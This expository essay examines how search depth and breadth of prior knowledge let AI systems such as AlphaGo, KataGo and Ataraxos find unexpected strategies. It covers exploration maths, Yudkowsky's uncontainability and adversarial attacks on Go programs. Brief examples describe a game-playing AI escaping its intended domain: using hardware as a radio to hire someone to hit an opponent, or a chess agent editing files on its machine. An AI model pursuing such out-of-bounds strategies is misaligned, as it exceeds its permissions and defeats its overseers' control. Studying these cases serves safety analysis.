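# Depth of search and breadth of prior knowledge as sources of novel strategies in AI systems

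## What search and prior knowledge are, and what it means to anticipate a strategy

An AI system that plays a game, writes a program or looks for a proof has to choose one course of action from a very large number. Occasionally it chooses one that nobody expected, including the people who built it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 such accounts from across machine learning, more than half of them told first-hand by the researchers involved. In one, a program proposed quantum optics experiments that looked impossible but later worked. The collection includes only surprising cases, so it doesn't show how often they occur, but it does show that they occur in many subfields.

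A system can find an unexpected strategy by searching through an enormous number of possibilities, or by starting with knowledge that leads it to the right one early. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, relied heavily on search. A language model pretrained on text about nearly every subject starts with a great deal of prior knowledge. Most systems use some of both.

Suppose a woman has forgotten the code to her four-dial bicycle lock. Trying codes is *search*, which means generating and evaluating many candidates, either before choosing an action or during training. Her hunches about which codes she would have picked are her *prior*, the probabilities she gives to candidates before she tries any. An AI system learns its prior from earlier data, and the *breadth* of the prior is the number of different domains that data covers. The shackle is the *evaluator*, because it opens only if the code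 is right. In other settings, the evaluator can be a game result, a test program, a proof checker or a value network, which is a neural network trained to estimate how good a position is.

While the owner only turns the dials, she is in a *closed domain*, where the rules fix the possible actions and she could write down all 10,000 of them. A locksmith looking at the same bicycle is in an *open domain*, where actions can have effects that aren't listed in any set of rules. He can cut the shackle, look for the code on the packaging, or notice that the post is short enough to lift the bicycle over it.

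A language model's prior is literally a probability distribution. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes how the model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability distribution over the next one, after which a separate decoding rule picks a token. People who call such a model "the average of the internet" confuse the distribution with one sample from it. A chat assistant's cautious voice comes largely from default settings, and an unusual idea may still be in the distribution at a low probability. Whether the model ever outputs it depends on the decoding rule. A rule that always picks the most probable token will give the same answer every time the same request is made.

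### The exchange rate

Suppose the prior gives a winning strategy the probability p, and the system draws candidates independently from the prior until the evaluator accepts one. The average number of draws is 1/p. The chance of at least one success in N draws is 1 − (1 − p)^N, and for small p that chance reaches 95% when N is about 3/p. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up a little.)

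If the owner of the lock remembers nothing about the combination, the probability p that a guess is right is 1/10,000. If she guesses at random and may repeat guesses, she needs 10,000 tries on average and about 30,000 for a 95% chance of opening the lock. After 10,000 tries, there is still a 37% chance that she has not opened it. A probability of 1/10,000 corresponds to 13.3 bits, because 2^13.3 is about 10,000.

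Then she remembers that she always uses the birth year of somebody in her family, which leaves a hundred codes. Now p is 1/100, which corresponds to 6.6 bits. She needs 100 tries on average, and about 300 for a 95% chance. That fact cuts the search a hundredfold, and each further bit of knowledge would halve it. Conversely, a system whose prior is a hundred times worse can compensate with a hundred times as many tries, if each try takes little enough time and compute.

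A person who never tries the same code twice would do somewhat better. If she tries candidates in order from most to least probable, she reaches one of probability p after at most 1/p tries, because the probabilities of more than 1/p candidates at least that likely would add up to more than 1. So 1/p becomes the maximum number of tries instead of the average, but the hundredfold saving stays the same.

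A long strategy is unlikely to be found by trying whole plans, because the probabilities of its steps multiply. Ten steps with a probability of 0.4 each give the whole plan a probability of about 1 in 9,500. If an evaluator can score unfinished plans, each step can be found separately, and the same plan takes 25 tries on average. Some cheap locks accidentally provide such an evaluator, because the shackle gives slightly at the right digit if you pull on it while turning a dial. A lock with four dials then takes at most ten tries per dial, or 40 in total, instead of 10,000. In game programs, a value network plays this role by scoring positions long before the game is over.

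Discoveries made through search can also become part of a system's prior knowledge, so it doesn't have to repeat the same search. In reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error that makes rewarded actions more likely, a system that tries an action it had a 1-in-10,000 chance of choosing, and is rewarded for it, will give that action a higher probability next time. In self-play, where a system improves by playing against versions of itself, this process can repeat over millions of games.

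No amount of search reaches a candidate with p = 0. If the forgotten code is the end of an old telephone number rather than a birth year, an owner who tries only birth years will never find it. Some decoding rules limit a language model in the same way by cutting off the improbable end of the distribution. A game program is limited by its set of available outputs, so one that can only output legal Go moves gives zero probability to any other action, such as bribing the referee.

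Search also needs an evaluator that recognises success, and even a small error rate can make most accepted candidates wrong. Suppose the evaluator wrongly accepts one in a thousand bad candidates. When p is 1/10,000, it accepts about ten bad candidates for every good one, so only 1 in 11 accepted candidates is real. When p is 1/100, about 10 in 11 are real. Prior knowledge therefore reduces the number of tries needed and also compensates for a faulty evaluator. A system that relies on many tries needs a stricter evaluator than one that starts from good guesses.

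### Levin's version

The computer scientist Leonid Levin gave this trade a formal treatment that does not depend on any particular prior. The usual measure of an object's complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, which ignores time: a very short program may need longer than the age of the universe to finish. Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, a paper that first came out in 1984, defines a quantity that charges for both:

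Kt(x) = the smallest value of (length of q + logarithm of the running time of q), over all programs q that output x.

Adding one bit to a program raises its Kt as much as doubling its running time. A 20-bit program that runs for about a thousand steps has a Kt of 30 bits, and so does a 10-bit program that runs for about a million steps. A long program that runs quickly can therefore be as hard to find as a short one that runs slowly.

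*Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) explains the search procedure behind this by starting with two algorithms. Someone who does not know which one will solve a problem can run both at half speed and finish in at most twice the time of the faster one. With infinitely many programs, equal shares are impossible, so the procedure gives each program of length l a fraction 2^−l of the computing time, checks every output, and discards those that are not solutions. A program of 13.3 bits gets 1/10,000 of the time and so takes 10,000 times as long as it would alone. The fraction 2^−l corresponds to p, and the exchange rate is the same.

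Levin showed that searching in order of increasing Kt is the fastest possible method, up to a constant factor, for any problem whose solutions a program can check efficiently. But the constant grows as 2^l, where l is the length in bits of the best program for the problem. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the size of 125 characters of text, the constant is about 10^301. Hutter says that the method is not usable in this form, and that checking also has to be fast. Jürgen Schmidhuber developed the first practical variants, which reuse subroutines from earlier, simpler problems and so in effect give the search a learned prior.

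The conditional form, Kt(x/y), represents knowledge as y, information that the program can read without adding to its length. If y is the owner's diary, a very short program can print the code of her lock. A broad prior resembles a very large y covering many subjects, and consulting it still takes time, which Kt counts. A learned prior differs from y in that it can assign high probability to a wrong answer, as when the owner is sure that the code was a birth year and it wasn't. Extra information in y never makes the shortest program for x longer, apart from a constant.

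### Why people fail to see a strategy coming

The arithmetic so far concerns a system finding a strategy. An observer trying to anticipate that strategy has their own prior and search budget, and can fail for quite different reasons.

Sometimes an observer cannot anticipate a strategy because they have too little computation. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, a page on the AI-safety wiki Arbital, gives the case of a novice playing against a strong chess program. The novice knows all the rules and could in principle work out every move the program will make, but cannot work through enough of the possibilities. Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. A program can surprise people while being worse than they are overall if it searches a part of the search space that they handle badly,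 and Yudkowsky thinks most anecdotes about surprising algorithms can be seen this way.

Sometimes an observer cannot anticipate a strategy because they lack the facts it depends on. Yudkowsky gives the example of showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the 11th century. That person would understand the problem of cooling a house and might well think of running river water over the surfaces, but the sketch would mean nothing to them because it depends on facts about pressure and temperature that nobody yet knew. Yudkowsky calls this strong uncontainability. According to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, people in the strong case do not know all the rules, whereas in the ordinary case they cannot effectively search the agent's options.

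Sometimes an observer fails to anticipate a strategy because they are wrong about where the domain ends. Yudkowsky points out that a perfect player of noughts and crosses can do no better than draw against a human who knows the basic strategies, unless the machine can use its transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch the opponent. The example is a joke, but any machine that plays a game is a physical computer in a physical room. In a real chess match, a player can distract the opponent or move a piece while nobody is looking. Similarly, a language-model agent that has to win at chess may be running on a machine whose files it can edit. An observer who misses such a strategy may have had all the necessary facts and enough time, but considered only moves on the board.

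In discussions of uncontainability, a domain is *rich* relative to an observer if its space of strategies is too large and irregular for the observer to search for all the best ones, and if its known workings give no easy way to prove that some outcome is out of reach. Richness therefore depends on the outcome in question as well as on the domain. For a novice playing a chess program, the game on the board is rich with respect to who wins, but not with respect to whether the program will knock the table over. Almost any real situation is rich in some respect, because real things affect one another through so many channels. It is debatable how much follows from this, since one can accept that the physical world is rich and still think that a particular program, with a single narrow output and limited computing power, will never find the unexpected strategies it allows.

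These failures call for different remedies. More time or a faster computer would help the chess novice, but not the 11th-century householder, who needs to learn some physics. The person who was thinking only about the board needs neither, and would usually have found the answer by asking what else the machine was connected to.

### Boden's types of creativity

The distinction between depth of search and breadth of knowledge resembles an older one in the study of creativity. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, distinguishes three ways of producing new ideas. *Exploratory* creativity finds ideas that the generative rules of a style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space, already allowed. *Combinational* creativity makes unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. *Transformational* creativity changes one of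 the rules. Boden's example is the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé, who had to give up the assumption that organic molecules are open strings of carbon atoms before he could propose that benzene is a ring.

In *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010), an essay for a general audience, Boden pairs each type of creativity with a kind of surprise. A combination surprises people because it is improbable, like an outsider winning the Derby. An exploratory idea surprises them because it fits a way of thinking they already had, yet they had never noticed the idea. A transformation surprises them because it had seemed impossible.

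It is useful, but only roughly right, to match exploration with search in a closed domain, combination with a broad prior, and transformation with a strategy from outside the supposed domain. Boden puts the chess program Deep Blue under combination because it found new combinations of moves inside a tightly constrained context, though most people would now call this search. She also admits there is no clear line between exploring a space and transforming it, because any rule change, however small, allows something that was impossible before.

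In 2009 Boden considered combination the hardest type of creativity for a computer, while exploration had gone much better. Programs could easily produce new pairings of ideas, but producing mostly interesting ones required the rich store of world knowledge that an adult human has and no program had. Pretraining on very large amounts of text goes some way towards supplying that knowledge. Telling the good combinations from the rest remains a problem, and Boden expected from the start, in *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, that evaluating ideas would be harder to automate than generating them.

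Boden also distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. The distinction matters for systems with broad prior knowledge, because a technique that surprises specialists in one field may be routine in another, and a system trained on both literatures can transfer it without inventing anything.

### Listing, ranking and recognition

"Nobody saw it coming" can mean several things, and three tests pull them apart.

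The *listing test* asks whether an informed observer could have put the strategy on a list of possibilities beforehand. In a closed domain the answer is always yes. AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, for example, was on any list of the legal moves. In an open domain a strategy can fail the test, although the result depends on how finely one describes the strategy. "The agent will cheat somehow" is too vague to count, and no reasonable list would contain the exact command that an agent typed. A fair entry is specific enough that somebody could have guarded against the strategy. People are also bad at remembering what they did not think of, so a list written before the event is much better evidence than an assurance afterwards that the trick was obvious.

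The *ranking test* asks how probable a human expert, or a model of one, considered the strategy beforehand. The exchange rate converts this probability to bits, so an expert who gave a move 1 chance in 10,000 was 13.3 bits away from it. The test is not very informative unless the observer is skilled. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* points out that anybody can be perfectly calibrated about a chess position with 20 legal moves by giving each move 5%, which takes no skill at chess.

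The same page includes a thought experiment about what a low ranking means. RandomBlue is an imaginary player that picks each move at random, using the probabilities you would have given to Deep Blue's moves. Your forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players. But when Deep Blue makes a move you thought improbable, you should expect to do worse in the game than you had expected, since it presumably saw something you missed. When RandomBlue makes an improbable move, you should expect to win sooner. Telling a discovery from a blunder therefore takes separate evidence that the strategy works, in addition to its low ranking.

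An expert passes the *recognition test* if, after seeing the strategy, they can tell that it works and why. A person can know that something works without knowing why. Somebody from the 11th century who stood next to a running air conditioner would know within minutes that it cooled the room, but could not explain how. Yudkowsky's example deliberately excludes learning from a demonstration, since his householder sees only the sketch, with no explanation. Recognition on sight is thus a stricter requirement than recognition after a trial, and a trial is safe only when failure would do little harm.

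The different reasons for surprise tend to leave different marks on the tests.

| Why the observer missed it | Listing | Ranking | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little computation (chess novice) | Passes, given the rules | Low probability | Usually possible after working through the consequences |
| Missing facts (air conditioner) | Fails | No probability to compare | Fails until somebody runs it or supplies the facts |
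| Wrong boundary (lifting the bicycle over the post) | Fails, though the facts were there | No probability, since it was never on the list | Immediate |

These are tendencies, and a real case can have more than one cause. The last row probably explains why observers find such cases embarrassing, since they understand the strategy at once but cannot explain why it was not on the list.

### Novel and learnable

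The three tests each apply to one strategy at a time, while *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a property of a whole sequence of strategies or other outputs, which it calls artifacts. It calls a system open-ended, from the point of view of an observer, if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable.

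Their observer has a statistical model that predicts later artifacts from earlier ones, and a loss that measures how bad each prediction was. The loss on artifact T, after the observer has seen the artifacts up to time t, is ℓ(t, T). The system is *novel* if, for any fixed t, every artifact T after t is followed by some artifact T′ with a higher expected loss, so that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. It is *learnable* if seeing more of the history always makes a given artifact easier to predict, so that E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T.

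A system is open-ended to an observer only if what it produces is both novel and learnable. A television showing random static is learnable until the observer works out that every pattern is equally likely, and then it is no longer novel. If somebody keeps switching the set to unrelated channels, there is always something new, but it isn't learnable because the earlier channels don't help predict the next. Hughes and colleagues also imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse finds the designs new but can learn nothing from them, which is close to a failure of recognition. An alien with vast knowledge of aerospace understands the designs and finds nothing new. Of the three observers, the system is open-ended only to a human student of engineering, who finds the designs new and can learn from them.

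Taken literally, the learnability condition is very strict, since every extra observation must improve the forecast of every later artifact. No human learner meets it, as Hughes and colleagues acknowledge with the example of someone reading through Wikipedia who eventually forgets what a derivative is and then finds the chain rule harder. They allow for systems that are open-ended only over some span of time. Their example is AdA, an agent trained on a huge variety of simulated tasks, whose novelty levels off after about a month.

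Hughes and colleagues give AlphaGo as their leading example of a system that meets the definition of open-endedness. During training, its successive versions play winning moves that professionals would consider improbable. Humans improve by studying these moves, but later versions still beat them. Hughes and colleagues also call AlphaGo narrow, because the rules of the game make the search tractable, and they think this kind of self-play cannot by itself produce science or technology that needs insight from several fields at once. Language models have that breadth, but Hughes and colleagues do not count the present ones as open-ended. They expect the most from systems that combine breadth with open-endedness.

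## Go: how AlphaGo came to play move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround more territory than the other, and a player who surrounds enemy stones captures them. A player typically has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess. No computer can search every continuation, and for decades Go programs played at amateur level. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. In March 2016, in Seoul, it beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one. It played move 37 in the second game of that match.

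*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues) describes the version that beat Fan. The version that beat Lee had larger networks and learned to judge positions from a different set of games, but it worked in much the same way.

### Where the candidates and the scores came from

AlphaGo's prior was a *policy network*, a neural network that takes a board position and returns a probability for every legal move. Silver and colleagues trained it on about 30 million positions from games on KGS, an online Go server, between players ranked 6 to 9 dan. At each training step, they adjusted the network to make the move the human had chosen slightly more probable. On positions it had not seen, the move it rated most probable matched the human's 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier network. This prior is narrow because it covers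 only one game, as one population of players played it.

Silver and colleagues then made a copy of the network and improved it by reinforcement learning, letting it play against earlier versions of itself. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of games, but AlphaGo played better with the original, human-trained network as the prior that proposed moves. They write that this is presumably because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

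The stronger copy was still useful for building the value network, which predicts who will win from a given position. When Silver and colleagues first trained this network on whole human games, it memorised the results, and its error on new positions was about twice its error on the training ones (0.37 against 0.19). So they had the stronger copy play some 30 million games against itself and took just one position from each, which brought the two errors almost level, at about 0.23. AlphaGo therefore got its candidate moves from human play and much of its judgement of positions from self-play, and move 37 seems to have arisen because the two conflicted.

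AlphaGo also evaluated positions by *rollout*. A small, fast program played both sides from a given position to the end of the game, and the result counted as a win or a loss. This program picked a move in 2 microseconds, against 3 milliseconds for the policy network, but agreed with the human choice only 24% of the time. A single rollout was very weak evidence about a position, but the average of thousands was informative.

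Silver and colleagues also measured each part's contribution by removing it and rating the resulting program on the Elo scale, where a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games. The full program on a single machine was rated 2,890. With a crude pattern-matcher in place of the policy network, it fell to 2,077. The policy network playing without any search was rated 1,517. Good search with a poor prior was stronger than a good prior with no search, but both were much weaker than the full program.

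### One simulation, step by step

Monte Carlo tree search combines these parts. The tree starts at the current position and branches into the possible moves, each of which leads to a new position with branches of its own. For every branch, the program stores the prior probability P, the number of visits so far, and Q, the average score of the positions reached through that branch. Q runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so a Q of 0.2 corresponds to a 60% chance of winning.

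Suppose AlphaGo is playing Black. A simulation starts at the current position and moves down the tree, choosing moves for Black and White in turn, until it reaches a position at the edge of the tree. The value network scores that position at, say, +0.2. A rollout from the same position ends in a loss for Black, which counts as −1. AlphaGo averages the two, so the position scores −0.4.

The program then goes back up the path and updates every branch it passed through before starting the next simulation. A branch that had nine visits with an average of 0.1 now has ten visits with an average of 0.05. Once a branch has more than 40 visits, the position it leads to joins the tree, and the policy network supplies prior probabilities for the moves available there.

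When the time for the move runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest Q, because a high average over a few visits may be luck. If the two moves differ, it searches for longer.

### The selection rule

At each step down the tree, the simulation chooses the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + visits)

where "total visits" counts the simulations that have passed through the position, "visits" counts those that went on to this particular move, and c is a constant that Silver and colleagues set to 5. The part after Q is a bonus for exploring. It is proportional to the prior, it shrinks every time the program tries the move, and it grows slowly while the program is busy with other moves.

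For example, one move might have a prior probability of only P = 0.0001, while the favourite has P = 0.4 and has received nearly all the visits so far.

| Simulations so far | Bonus of the untried move | Bonus of the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 × 0.0001 × 100 / 1 = 0.05 | 5 × 0.4 × 100 / 10,001 = 0.02 |
| 100,000 | 5 × 0.0001 × 316 / 1 = 0.16 | 5 × 0.4 × 316 / 100,001 = 0.006 |

After 10,000 simulations, the untried move's bonus is 0.03 larger than the favourite's, which is worth 1.5 percentage points of winning chance. After 100,000, the difference is about 0.15, or 7.6 points. The longer the search runs, the larger the favourite's lead in winning chance must be to keep the program from trying other moves.

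If all the candidate moves score equally well, the rule distributes visits roughly in proportion to P, because that keeps their bonuses equal. A move with P = 0.0001 then gets its first visit after about 10,000 simulations. That is again about 1/p, as with independent guesses, although a tree search is more complicated.

AlphaGo can take much longer to try an untried move if it already has a good one. If the favourite has a Q of 0.2 and an untried move starts from a Q of 0, as it did in a later version of the program, AlphaGo explores the untried move only after about 168,000 simulations. That was still feasible, because one processor thread could run about 1,000 rollouts a second from an empty board, and the version that beat Fan had 1,202 processors.

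The prior matters less each time the program tries the move. In the lower row of the table, the bonus of 0.16 drops to 0.08 after one visit and to 0.014 after ten, so the choice then depends mostly on the move's Q. If Q is well above the favourite's, nearly all later simulations go to the new move, and it eventually has the most visits. If Q is low, the program tries the move a few times and goes back to the favourite. A very low prior therefore delays a good move but doesn't exclude it, provided the search runs long enough and the evaluators score the move correctly.

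(P in these sums is the stored value. AlphaGo rescales the network's probabilities before storing them, so an output of exactly one in 10,000 would not go into the tree as exactly 0.0001.)

### The fifth-line shoulder hit

Move 37 was a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge of the board. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side facing the centre, to press it towards the edge. Go players learn to play shoulder hits on the third or fourth line. One on the fifth line allows the opponent an extra row of territory along the side, which players conventionally considered too much to give away.

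Dharna and colleagues reprint an interview in which David Silver, who led the project and was in Seoul, recalls that Go players thought the operator might have misplaced the stone. They also publish a new account by Marc Lanctot, who was watching with colleagues in DeepMind's London office. Lucas Baker, who knew both Go and the program well and was explaining the games to the room, paused, then said he wouldn't expect to see such a move in a human game. For the next hour or two, the people who had built AlphaGo tried to work out what its plan might be. Lee took about 15 minutes to play his reply. He said afterwards that he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine calculating probabilities, and that this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

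Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the company's web page about the program, gives move 37 "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used", without specifying by whom. Since AlphaGo got its move probabilities from a network trained to predict human moves, the figure is best read as that network's estimate of how likely a strong human was to play there. It is neither a count from game records nor the chance that AlphaGo would choose the move, which depended on the search. Nobody can really check the estimate, because the position occurred only once. It is a round number from a model of online players, and a model of the world's top professionals might have given a different one.

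After 36 moves, about 325 points on the board were empty, so a random choice among them would have landed on move 37 with a probability of about 1 in 325. AlphaGo's policy network gave the move a probability about 30 times smaller, because it had learned from human games to avoid this kind of move.

Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, reasons from the 2016 paper that the move must have had a very high Q to outweigh its low prior probability. He considers the rollouts an unlikely source of that Q because the rollout program also learned from human games. That leaves the value network, which learned from self-play. The later *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, makes this more plausible. It explains that the value network in the Lee match learned from fast games that AlphaGo played against itself, instead of games between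 policy networks without search, and that this process was repeated several times. The network's judgement therefore already reflected a lot of earlier search. But neither the 2016 paper nor the later one gives the visit count or Q of move 37, so this remains an inference from how the program works.

Bailey answers no to the question in the title. Another training run might never have explored such positions, and then the value network would not have learned to score them highly. Even the same trained program might not have reached the move in time, because its search used random rollouts.

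Move 37 passes the listing test, as every legal move does. It does about as badly on the ranking test as a good move can, if we accept the policy network as a model of an expert. Experts did come to recognise it as a good move, but only after seeing what followed, and with the knowledge that AlphaGo had won. Many of the people in the London room could not explain the move when it appeared, and commentators first suspected an error but came to admire it over the course of the game. Silver says players now consider it reasonable and that it has become part of Go knowledge.

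Google DeepMind calls the move pivotal. Later and stronger Go programs rate it as one of several good moves, and by their estimates it did not decide the game. Their networks also readily suggest it before any search, as one would expect if training has since taught them what AlphaGo had to find by searching. Move 37 is good evidence that a program can correctly overrule a human prior, but weaker evidence that the program found something decisive that people could not see.

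### AlphaGo Zero and the corner openings

AlphaGo Zero, the program in the 2017 paper, learned without human games, starting from random play and given only the rules. A single network supplied both the move probabilities and the position scores. After each search, training moved the network's probabilities towards those the search had produced. In three days the program played 4.9 million games against itself, with 1,600 simulations for each move. It then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

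A program that relies on its own prior may stop trying moves to which the prior has come to assign low probability. To counter this, Silver and colleagues mixed random noise, with a weight of 25%, into the move probabilities at the current position during self-play. Spread over 361 points, the noise adds about 0.0007 to each on average, seven times the probability that the old network gave to move 37. The noise is very uneven, so in any single search it mostly helps a few moves, but over millions of games it helps nearly every move at some point.

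Human players have worked out standard corner sequences, called joseki, over centuries. Silver and colleagues recorded when and how often these sequences appeared in the program's self-play games. Five that professionals commonly use appeared during the three days of training. At 10 hours the program favoured a weak corner move. At 47 hours its most frequent corner sequence was one that professionals also play, in which a player invades the corner at the point where the two third lines cross. Later it preferred a variation that professionals had not known.

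The program's rediscovery of the human sequences from scratch is decent evidence that they were sound, since it had no way of copying them. The later change is harder to interpret, because a sequence can drop out of self-play when it loses by a very small margin, and frequency alone does not show how large the margin was. The change does show that many strong players had left some good variations unexplored, despite centuries of studying this part of the game more closely than almost any other.

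AlphaGo Zero also learned things in a different order from humans. Beginners soon learn about ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, repeating the same step until the group escapes or runs out of room. AlphaGo Zero came to understand ladders surprisingly late. It played far better than an otherwise identical network trained on human games, but it predicted professionals' moves less accurately (49% correct against 54%).

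Silver says that top players now study AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences. He has since argued, with the computer scientist Richard Sutton, that AI in general will go beyond human knowledge by learning from its own experience. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. The study used a superhuman Go program to compare the winning chances after each human move with those after the program's own choice, which required 58 billion simulated game patterns. The quality of human moves rose significantly after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

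Lanctot takes this as showing that people play better because of AI's creative moves. The study's conclusion is rightly more cautious. It compares periods, without a group of professionals who had no access to the programs, and players who train with a strong program get instant corrections of ordinary mistakes as well as new ideas. But the finding about novelty fits the account that move 37 and its successors made people more willing to try things. It is also a much stronger recognition test than the reactions on the day, because players who admired the moves without understanding them would probably not have used them to their advantage.

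### Move 78, and how to beat a superhuman program

Lee won the fourth game. According to Google DeepMind, his move 78, which players call God's Touch, had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, the same as move 37.

AlphaGo probably failed to foresee the opponent's move because of the same rule that delayed its own unlikely moves. The search also uses the human-trained prior for the opponent's replies. In a position several moves ahead that perhaps 1,000 simulations have reached, an untried reply with P = 0.0001 gets a bonus of only about 0.016, so the program will hardly ever examine it. Far more simulations go into choosing AlphaGo's own next move, so the program is more likely to examine a surprising move of its own than a surprising reply.

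The prior is only part of the explanation, because the value network also misjudged the position. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote during the game that AlphaGo had made its mistake on move 79, after Lee had placed his stone, and that the value network's estimate of AlphaGo's chances stayed at about 70% until around move 87. Lee had found an equally improbable move while examining only a tiny fraction of the positions that AlphaGo did, which suggests that a person's intuition about where to look can substitute for a great many simulations.

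Stronger programs still have such weaknesses, and people can find them systematically. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a strong open-source successor to AlphaGo Zero. KataGo stayed fixed while the attacking program learned, and the attacker's search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

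The attacking program plays Go badly, and amateurs can beat it. It usually wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo's network keeps rating the group as safe until it is too late to save it, though a person looking at the board can see what is happening. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, learned the method and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program.

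The attack works because the network learns from self-play, and two good players seldom create a position like this. The network has seen hardly any such positions, so its evaluations of them are unreliable. More search helps, but it relies on the same network to choose which moves to explore and to evaluate the resulting positions. The weakness is also hard to fix. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences, including training against the attack, and newly trained attackers defeated all of them.

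By the three tests, the ring attack closely resembles move 37. Its moves are all legal, few people would have ranked the plan highly against a superhuman opponent, and a competent player understands it once shown it. But here the superhuman program also failed to anticipate the plan. Millions of self-play games had made the program far better than any person at positions that occur between good players, and left it with a weakness that a patient amateur can exploit.

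### Stratego, where half of the board is hidden

The board game Stratego is harder to search than Go, where both players see everything. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks, including bombs and a flag, and wins by capturing the other's flag. A piece shows its rank only when it fights. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, and a program cannot simply search the tree of moves because it doesn't know which position it is in. Google DeepMind (2022) explained that game-tree search did not scale well enough for Stratego, and its program DeepNash did not use it. DeepNash reached expert level but did not clearly surpass the best human players.

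*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that searches even though some pieces are hidden. Ataraxos learned from 163 million games against itself, without human games. After that training, the finished networks played more games against themselves, which were used to train a belief network to predict the hidden pieces from what a player can see. Before each move, Ataraxos uses the belief network to sample plausible arrangements of the enemy pieces. It tries its candidate moves in each arrangement, plays 40 moves ahead using its own move network for both sides, and averages the scores of the resulting positions. It then raises the probabilities of the candidates that did well and draws its move from the updated probabilities. In the match settings, this took 1,000 playouts and about 1.3 seconds per move.

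Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* dates the decisive match to July 2025. Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Training Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), a summary of an Ars Technica report, includes the Ataraxos team's estimate that training DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million. The failure to anticipate this result was partly a misjudgment about search, which looked hopeless in such a game to a leading laboratory in 2022. Within a few years, a small academic team made it work by sampling possibilities for the hidden information instead of listing them all.

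Ataraxos also plays differently from people. According to Spider's Web's *AI nauczyła się blefować. Najlepsi ludzie nie dali jej rady* (2026), a Polish news report on the study, it uses some popular bluffs less often than humans do, takes risks that experienced players usually avoid, and holds on to pieces that people often give up early. A good Stratego player has to be unpredictable, so a strategy consists largely of how often the player does each thing. An expert may be familiar with each bluff but would have ranked the mixture low. The mixture is also harder to recognise than a single astonishing move, since one game shows only a few samples from it.

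Niemeijer could study Ataraxos between games over three weeks, Sokota and colleagues had told him that it would not adapt to him, and he earned more if he won. This gave him a fairer chance to find a weakness than Lee had in five games, but Niemeijer did not find one that worked repeatedly. However, the attack on KataGo came from a program that practised against a fixed opponent over a huge number of games, so 20 games against one person cannot rule out a similar weakness in Ataraxos. The belief network is an obvious place to look for one, because it learned to read opponents who play as Ataraxos does. Sokota and colleagues trained it in a way that should help with unfamiliar positions, but an opponent who moves pieces for quite different reasons might still mislead it.

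## Chess: how discoveries made by search become a network's knowledge

Before neural networks, chess programmers argued for decades about whether to give a program more search or more knowledge. The knowledge was in a scoring formula, which counted the pieces and might add points for a safe king or an open line for a rook. Adding more of these terms made the scores more accurate but slowed the program, so it searched fewer moves ahead.

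In the 1970s, Hans Berliner, a computer scientist who had been world correspondence chess champion, described the best-known weakness of search, which he called the horizon effect. A program that looks a fixed number of moves ahead cannot detect a loss that lies one move further on. It may even give up pawns for nothing, because each sacrifice delays the loss until it falls outside the search.

Strong measurements supported those who preferred search. *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) cites experiments in which a program that searched one move deeper than its opponent scored about 80%, a lead of some 240 Elo points, however deep both were already searching. In Othello and draughts, each extra move of depth was worth less than the one before, and the paper argues that the same is true of chess. *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing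 Programs Revisited* (Junghanns and Schaeffer, 1997) attributes the apparently steady gains to peculiarities of chess and of chess programs. In the same year, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *A Gamut of Games*, Schaeffer (2001) writes that Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and Kasparov two, and he admires the human champions for holding out so long.

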